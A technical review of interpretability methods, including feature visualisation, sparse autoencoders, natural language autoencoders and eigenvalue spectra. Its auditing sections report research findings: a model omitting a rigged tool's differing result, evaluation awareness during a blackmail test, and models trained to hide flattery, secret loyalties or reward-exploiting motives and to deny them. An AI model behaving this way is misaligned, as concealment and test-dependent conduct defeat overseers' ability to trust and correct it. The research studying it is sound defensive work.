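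*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising the unit's activation. It records the activations of every channel in a few layers for a set of real images, either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly activate the unit. It then adjusts the generated image until its activations have the same distribution. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of values and takes the mean squared difference. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the real images and 4, 5, 5 and 5 in the generated one, the comparison pushes most of the generated values down. Activation maximisation doesn't limit how many positions have high values, which is why its pictures often repeat the same eye or ear many times. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit,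 so that the picture for a unit that responds to beaks does not include the grass behind the bird.

ResNet50, a common image classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. A separate model, CLIP, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's pictures, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's pictures. These figures show that VITAL's pictures resemble their classes, but they are weaker evidence about what the unit responds to, because VITAL creates that resemblance by using real images of the class as its target.

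All strong constraints have this problem. A researcher can restrict the search to the output of an image generator, and the latest methods adjust the generator's text prompt instead of the pixels. The results can look like photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that simpler, hand-designed constraints may also introduce bias.

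### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which other images activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of the image classifier Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). Ten participants saw example images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They chose correctly in 82% of trials when the examples were synthetic images made by the *Feature Visualization* method, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the examples were natural images, included only as a baseline, they chose correctly in 92% of trials, answered 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident.

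A second experiment with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of natural images and found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a natural one. Both experiments made the task as easy as possible, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the dataset.

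Participants can pick the right photograph without knowing which part of it matters. Synthetic images should help here, since they are supposed to isolate the cause of the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, one with a square patch covered where this reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts.

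Different groups of crowd workers saw different reference images. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images and 60% with none. Natural images, a mixture of the two, and natural images with everything blurred except the important patch all gave 66% to 67%. Synthetic images helped a little, but they had no significant advantage over a simple dataset search. Workers who saw no reference images still reached 60% from the photographs alone, perhaps by assuming that a unit responds to the main object.

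Fel and colleagues used a similar task to test MACO. They recruited 191 participants and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. In a pilot study, participants who saw no pictures scored 83%, because the less harmful patch often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object. Each participant judged 57 pairs of images, covering 19 classes and three networks. Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing MACO's pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 2 and 2.5, while the older Fourier pictures made no significant difference. The study had no group that saw natural images, so it does not show whether MACO's pictures are more useful than top-activating examples. It also tested only output units, which stand for classes with familiar names.

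Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well a picture fitted a word, rate how well it matched images that activated the unit, and describe it in their own words. VITAL scored best on all three tasks. The ratings measure how recognisable the pictures are, whereas the earlier experiments measured whether people could predict activations. VITAL also came first in a further study modelled on those multiple-choice experiments.

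### Whether larger models are easier to read

Larger models might have units that are easier to interpret, since they have enough units for each feature to have its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some models had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

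Neither model size nor the amount of training data made units easier to interpret. With natural images, participants scored about 80% for every model, though slightly lower for the most modern designs than for GoogLeNet. They scored higher with natural images than with synthetic ones for all nine models. The 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because knowing what activates a unit most was little help in predicting its response to somewhat less extreme images. In a harder version of the experiment, run on two of the models, the photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones.

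Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the wrong photograph when it resembled the weakly activating images. ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in the 2023 study, 83% against 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline. The flaw cannot explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results, because natural images also beat synthetic ones when participants saw no weakly activating images.

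Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that didn't involve choosing between photographs. They studied features that were not single units but directions from sparse autoencoders, which split activation vectors into a large set of learned directions. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine top-activating images and heat maps of where the feature was active in each. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described it in words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from large general collections and serve as a basis for many tasks.

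On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of the two label-trained models scored 86. The four foundation models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. For these four, the descriptions also fitted the images less well, and different people's descriptions agreed less. Participants felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. Performance on image tasks did not correlate significantly with interpretability, but with only six models the test could reliably detect only a very strong relationship.

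Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored much higher. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found no reliable one. The first result compares whole models and the second compares units, but together they make it uncertain whether training for more localised features would help. Both studies found that better performance has not brought more readable units.

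### How the network processes the pictures

A visualisation can look like a cat and activate the "cat" unit, and yet reach that unit through different parts of the network than photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for the *Feature Visualization* method in Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer, because each of these stands for a known class. For every layer, they measured how similar the activations were between

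- two photographs of the same class
- photographs of two different classes
- a photograph and the visualisation of the same class.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from highest to lowest. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 as similar as photographs of different classes.

The visualisations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers. There, the activations for a visualisation of the "cat" unit were about as dissimilar to those for photographs of cats as to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

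A visualisation could reasonably differ from photographs in colour and fine texture, which would explain a low score in the earliest layers. It should still match photographs in the middle layers, where earlier research had found units for parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They checked one method, and newer ones may do better. A good score would be less informative for VITAL, because VITAL optimises its pictures to produce natural activations in intermediate layers. Geirhos and colleagues also stress that passing the check would not by itself make a method trustworthy.

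They also showed that a model's owner can change these pictures almost at will while barely changing the model's behaviour on ordinary images, so an outside auditor should not rely on the pictures.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect visualisation method would be limited, because a function's highest and lowest points do not determine its other values. If f is the output of the example network for inputs between 0 and 1, then f and its fourth power, f⁴, both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and a maximum of 1 wherever x1 + x2 = 1. The method would therefore give identical results for both, although they differ at other inputs. At (0.3, 0.3), for example, f is 0.6, which is closer to the maximum, and f⁴ is about 0.13, which is closer to the minimum.

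Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose someone knows a function's maximum and minimum values and where they occur. Guessing the midpoint between the two values is always wrong by at most half the range. The theorem states that no other way of using this information guarantees a smaller error, even if they also know that the function is a neural network or consists of linear pieces. For every such function, another of the same kind has the same maximum and minimum but differs from the prediction by at least half the range at some input. The information doesn't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a given input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

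The maximum and minimum are enough to identify only very simple functions, such as a linear function of a single input, where two points determine the line. With more than one input, different linear functions can have the same maximum and minimum at the same points. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they give 0.9 and 0.1.

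The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualisations can still support useful guesses. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations far better than chance from synthetic images, so real units must be more regular than the theorem's worst cases. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations together with dataset examples to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. In the example network, the input (0.5, 0.5) might suggest that the output is highest when the inputs add up to 1. A researcher could test this hypothesis on (0.2, 0.8), where it predicts a high output, and (0.9, 0.9), where it predicts a lower one. The network's outputs are 1 and 0.2, as predicted.

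### Patterns that come from the dataset

Top-activating examples avoid the problems of synthetic images, but they can suggest a meaning that doesn't hold in another dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 activations. The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 were all about the meaning of a song. The unit's top-activating sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking objects out of a bag or pocket.

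To measure how common this was, the researchers collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. Some sets contained a unit's top-activating sentences. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 activations). The rest contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

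| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top-activating examples were real, since random sentences seldom had any. But random directions produced patterns as often as single units did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that the unit has a special role in the network. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

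They trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges its vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. The four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's space, which a simple linear classifier could tell apart, so the same direction can seem to represent different topics in different datasets. Annotators' mistakes also contributed to the illusion.

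Not every pattern was an illusion of this kind. Along some units' directions, the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily, sometimes in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took a similar approach, drawing its top-activating examples from a collection of many kinds of text and checking that each set came from at least two kinds. It studied only units that raise the probability of one specific next word, which were expected to behave more consistently. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit's highest activations all came from one kind of text, and it did not study lower activations.

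Image networks may differ. According to *Feature Visualization*, random directions in Inception-V1 often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. The article bases this on its authors' experience and does not report a blind count like the one for BERT.

### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Some units have no single meaning. Researchers call them polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in Inception-V1 whose varied pictures include cats, foxes and cars. In the example network, if x1 meant "there is a cat" and x2 meant "there is a car", h1 would be 1 for either. A researcher could not tell from h1 alone which was present, and one who saw only top-activating examples with cats would miss the cars.

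The most common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory. Suppose two features, p and q, are never negative and are usually zero. One number, s = p − q, can store both. If only p is present, s is positive, and max(0, s) recovers p. If only q is present, s is negative, and max(0, −s) recovers q. The method fails only when both are present, which is rare if each feature is rare. However, s does not have a single meaning. A purely linear readout separates the two features much less well, leaving at least half of each one's variance unexplained.

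Polysemantic units can also occur when a layer has enough dimensions to give every feature a perpendicular direction. Suppose two units store p + q and p − q, where p and q are the values of two features. Both units respond to both features, but the features lie along perpendicular directions, and halving the sum and difference of the activations recovers p and q exactly. Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap, since the behaviour of single units can't distinguish superposition from this case.

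In both cases, one unit's top-activating examples mix unrelated things, or show only whichever one produces the highest activations. A researcher would learn more from the directions along which the network stores its features. These directions are difficult to find because, as the experiment on BERT shows, even a random direction can appear to have a meaning. Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used method of searching for them.

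## Turning a language model's activations into words

Gradient ascent can produce an image that strongly activates a unit in an image network because a pixel's colour can change by any small amount. Text cannot change this gradually because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient ascent on the vectors that represent tokens usually ends at vectors that match no token. Researchers who study language models therefore represent activations with words, either taken from the input or computed from the activations.

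### Colouring the tokens

The simplest display prints a text and shades each token by one unit's activation there. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this display in a tool for checking interpretations of language models. The tool draws its passages from all four quarters of the range of activation strength, so the reader also sees weak and moderate activations.

Shading shows the same information as the numbers, so the reader still has to find the pattern. One expert who used the tool looked for the idea "missing" in a set of shaded passages, found few matches and rejected that description. After looking more closely, the expert found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the description.

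### The logit lens

A language model finishes by turning its last activation vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this with an output matrix U, which has one row per token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as

LL(h) = the k highest-scoring tokens in U · norm(h)

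where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, norm is the model's final normalisation and k is often 30. The method requires no training.

The logit lens assumes that the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. This is plausible for the residual stream, since each block only adds to it. The example network has no residual stream. Its output weights (1, −2) give the correct answers when applied to the hidden layer, but give 0, −2, 1 and −1 when applied directly to x1 and x2. Tuned versions of the lens try to fix such mismatches by learning a correction for each layer.

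Even with matching coordinates, the lens can only list single tokens. No single token means "the user is probably not a native speaker", so the reader would have to guess this from a list of related words.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace the vocabulary with a dictionary learned from the activations. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of numbers f, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

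- f = max(0, E·h + b)
- ĥ = D·f + c

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss, which in a common form is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Kim and colleagues studied an SAE that splits the 3,584 numbers in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into 16,384 features. In SAEs of this kind, fewer than 1% of the features are usually active on any one token.

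Suppose a single unit stores two rare features, p and q, as s = p − q. An SAE can set f1 = max(0, s) and f2 = max(0, −s), and rebuild s as f1 − f2. If s is 3, then f1 = 3 and f2 = 0, with a penalty of 3λ. The values 5 and 2 would also rebuild 3, but their penalty is 7λ, so training leads towards the solution with one active feature. The penalty also makes active features slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, f1 = 3 gives a loss of 0.6, while f1 = 2.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.58, for a loss of 0.59. Researchers often fix the length of the columns of D, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

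Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this loss would be just as low if nobody could read the features. A language model labels a feature afterwards by reading passages that activate it and writing down what they have in common. A second language model then uses the label to try to tell activating passages from others, or correctly marked tokens from randomly marked ones. Its accuracy is the label's score.

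Such a score cannot distinguish what a feature represents from something that merely occurs alongside it. Even random directions in BERT had top-activating sentences with a recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues similarly report that SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### When experts check the labels

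Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability experts to check the 16,384 features of the Gemma SAE, each with three labels from different language models. The experts gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand in about two hours. Classifiers trained on their judgements then sorted the rest.

In all three sessions, roughly 45% to 51% of the features got labels that fitted, and roughly 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern to label. Better labels would not help with the second group, because the fault lies in the SAE. One of the researchers labelled 233 features as a reference, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement with this reference was measured by macro-F1, an average over the categories that runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed features and wrong assignments. The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers' labels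 scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Fixed thresholds on automatic scores alone passed 58% of the patternless features as well explained.

Some faults in a feature become visible only when it is compared with another. Feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Both labels were accurate, but comparing the features suggested that the first covered every word with that prefix except "state", an exception with no conceptual basis. Someone who used feature 13143 to detect the prefix would miss a very common word and would have no reason to suspect this from the label.

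The experts put 57, 18 and 42 features in the category for arbitrary splits of this kind. The tool finds candidates by comparing the features' directions. By default it shows only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.40, so it would miss a split between less similar directions.

### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE can describe an activation only as a combination of entries from its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

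1. The activation verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
2. The activation reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer under study, reads only this description and computes a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

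The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement because gradients do not pass through a choice of words. In the openly released versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more probable.

Two unmodified copies of the model would produce nonsense at first, so the researchers gave them a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 summarised the features of each text that a language model might use to predict the next token. The verbaliser then learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it was after the warm start. Low reconstruction error does not require readable text. In some early runs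 without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average vector h̄, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and full training on three Claude models raised it to 0.6–0.8.

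### Testing the descriptions

Nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew some of the content. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. To check whether the two copies had developed a secret code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages or translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only a little, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words matters.

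The researchers tested descriptions by editing them and changing the model's activations to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found "rabbit" in the description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line. They replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

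In another experiment, a prompt requested an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applying the difference in the same way made the model give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that the model acts on. Šekrst and Geld object that the added vector contains the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the altered state affects the answer, but not whether that state should be called a belief.

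### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, often before the prompt gave any plausible reason for the switch. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such data, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

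In a second case, the model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence an output, supported this account.

In the audit, the researchers also looked for evaluation awareness, internal signs that a model is treating its input as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming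 problems, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations with users.

The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal direction for evaluation awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The results therefore show that the activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

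Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false statements. One description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. In a check against the input text, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named things and 24% of its claims about details. The researchers therefore read descriptions for themes, trust claims more when they recur at several tokens, and check findings by other methods.

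They also note that the verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a given phrase, and the verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Does good reconstruction show that the text is true?

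The example network shows that false descriptions can allow better reconstruction than true ones. Its hidden vectors for the four binary inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), with a total variance of 0.6875. Suppose a verbaliser correctly writes either "exactly one input is on" or "the inputs are equal". When the inputs are equal, the reconstructor can do no better than the midpoint of (0, 0) and (2, 1), which is (1, 0.5). The average squared error over all four inputs is then 0.625, and the FVE is only 0.09. Now suppose the verbaliser writes "cat" for (0, 0), "dog" for (1, 0) and "bird" for (2, 1). A reconstructor trained with it can rebuild every vector exactly, so the FVE is 1 even though every description is false.

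Denamganaï proves that every reconstruction score stays the same if someone consistently swaps the meanings of the words and the reconstructor undoes the swap. But a person who reads the words normally would learn something false.

In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA in the usual way and gave another a warm start on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language model judged 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible given the input text. The usual NLA made a larger share of plausible claims, but that share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

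The false descriptions still contained useful clues. Most of them quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph, which was about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A false detail can survive training if it helps to identify the activation, but training removes text that has no connection to the activation. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps.

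Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA to a false alternative and ran the reconstructor again. The reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation did contain the topic. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims.

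More training does not reliably make an NLA's descriptions more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the input text. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different invented names. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

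The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97% to 99% of cases. These checks compare descriptions with the input text, so they cannot directly measure whether statements about the model's reasoning are true. Descriptions often get the theme right, but good reconstruction shows only that a description helps to identify an activation, not that any particular sentence in the description is true.

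In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that directly rewarded claims a language model could verify and penalised false ones. Verifiable claims became substantially more accurate. But using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, and the language model could not check claims about anything beyond the text.

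### Comparisons on auditing tasks

A tool may help an auditor even if many of its statements are false, as long as it suggests the right thing to check. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different tools help, using 56 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and to deny it. An automated auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, did somewhat better and beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The study did not include NLAs.

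Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to exploit known errors in the system that scores answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. Success depended on the layer, and the text produced by NLAs trained on a later layer included some of the odd behaviours but not the motive behind them.

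Both studies used behaviours that researchers had trained into the models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected behaviours that arose without that training. In one, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A language model had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs often included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

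Denamganaï measured how well each method helps a reader, itself a language model, reject false summaries of a conversation. The reader had to pick the true summary from among rivals with one or two altered claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with mismatched evidence and 100% is perfect. NLA descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, an activation oracle scored 19%, and the logit lens scored at most 7%. Reading the conversation itself gave 92% to 100%.

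Tools that read activations would be most useful where the transcript does not contain the answer. In one such case, Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the writer's essay. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone.

The descriptions were worse at revealing whether a misleading hint had caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on this task stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that the activations may contain little information about the hint's effect. Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation, at least for the two models in that study, because a linear probe could read the hint's effect from the activation even though the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

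## Summarising a weight matrix by its eigenvalues

Unlike activations, weights do not depend on the input, but a large network has too many of them to read one by one. A single layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 9,216 × 4,096 weights, or about 38 million. Researchers can summarise such a matrix by its eigenvalues, which they can compute without any data. Some researchers believe the eigenvalues also show how well the layer has been trained, but several papers from 2026 disagree about this.

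### From weights to eigenvalues

Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has N rows and M columns, with N ≥ M (otherwise, the researcher transposes W first). The matrix WᵀW has M eigenvalues λ, counting repeats, and none is negative. As in principal component analysis, each eigenvalue has a unit eigenvector v that satisfies WᵀWv = λv. If the layer receives v as its input, the vector of weighted sums Wv, before biases are added, has length √λ. A large eigenvalue therefore corresponds to an input direction that the layer amplifies, and a zero eigenvalue corresponds to a direction that has no effect on the layer.

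In the example network, both rows of the hidden weight matrix W are (1, 1), so every entry of WᵀW is 2 and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 belongs to the direction in which x1 and x2 increase equally. Changing them by equal and opposite amounts has no effect, because the layer depends only on their sum, so that direction has eigenvalue 0.

The eigenvalue spectrum is the distribution of all M eigenvalues, usually plotted as a histogram. Reordering the hidden units changes the matrix but not the spectrum. Four measures condense the spectrum into a single number:

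- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues, which is also the square root of the sum of all squared weights.
- The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue. It is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input vector.
- The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the stable rank is k.
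- The tail exponent, alpha, describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Networks start with random weights, and the eigenvalues of a random matrix are far from equal. To recognise what training has added, a researcher needs to know which spectrum chance alone would produce. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the answer for large matrices whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². If Q = N/M, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N lie almost entirely between

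λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

and their density in this range is

Q · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

With σ² = 1, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns. Martin and Mahoney (2018) estimate in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* that, for matrices of the size they studied, chance shifts the largest eigenvalue by no more than about 0.02 from the upper edge. An eigenvalue well above that edge is therefore evidence that the weights are no longer independent random numbers.

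Martin and Mahoney found that small networks departed slightly from the law and large networks much more. In one small image classifier, the eigenvalues of a 512-by-512 layer ended at about 3.2 before training. After training, most still followed the law, but a few lay beyond the edge, the largest at about 7.2. The Frobenius norm hardly changed, so the stable rank fell by about half. LeNet5, a network from the 1990s that reads handwritten digits, showed the same pattern, with an edge at about 3.5 and outliers up to 25. AlexNet's eigenvalues thinned out gradually towards 30 with no visible edge, and no choice of σ² made the law fit well.

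### Fitting a power law to the tail

To describe a gradual tail of this kind, researchers fit a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues above some threshold λ_min is proportional to λ^(−α). With logarithmic scales on both axes, it is a straight line with slope −α. A smaller alpha means a heavier tail, in which very large eigenvalues are less rare. The standard estimate uses the n eigenvalues at or above the threshold:

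α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min)

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a threshold of 1, the logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. They add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. Some papers omit the 1, which gives 0.96 for the same eigenvalues. The values of alpha below include the 1 unless otherwise noted.

If someone multiplies every weight by 10, each eigenvalue grows by a factor of 100. This changes the norms but not the stable rank or alpha, which depend only on the ratios between eigenvalues:

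| Measure | Eigenvalues 1, 2, 4, 8 | Eigenvalues 100, 200, 400, 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 3.87 | 38.7 |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | 28.3 |
| Stable rank | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Alpha | 1.96 | 1.96 |

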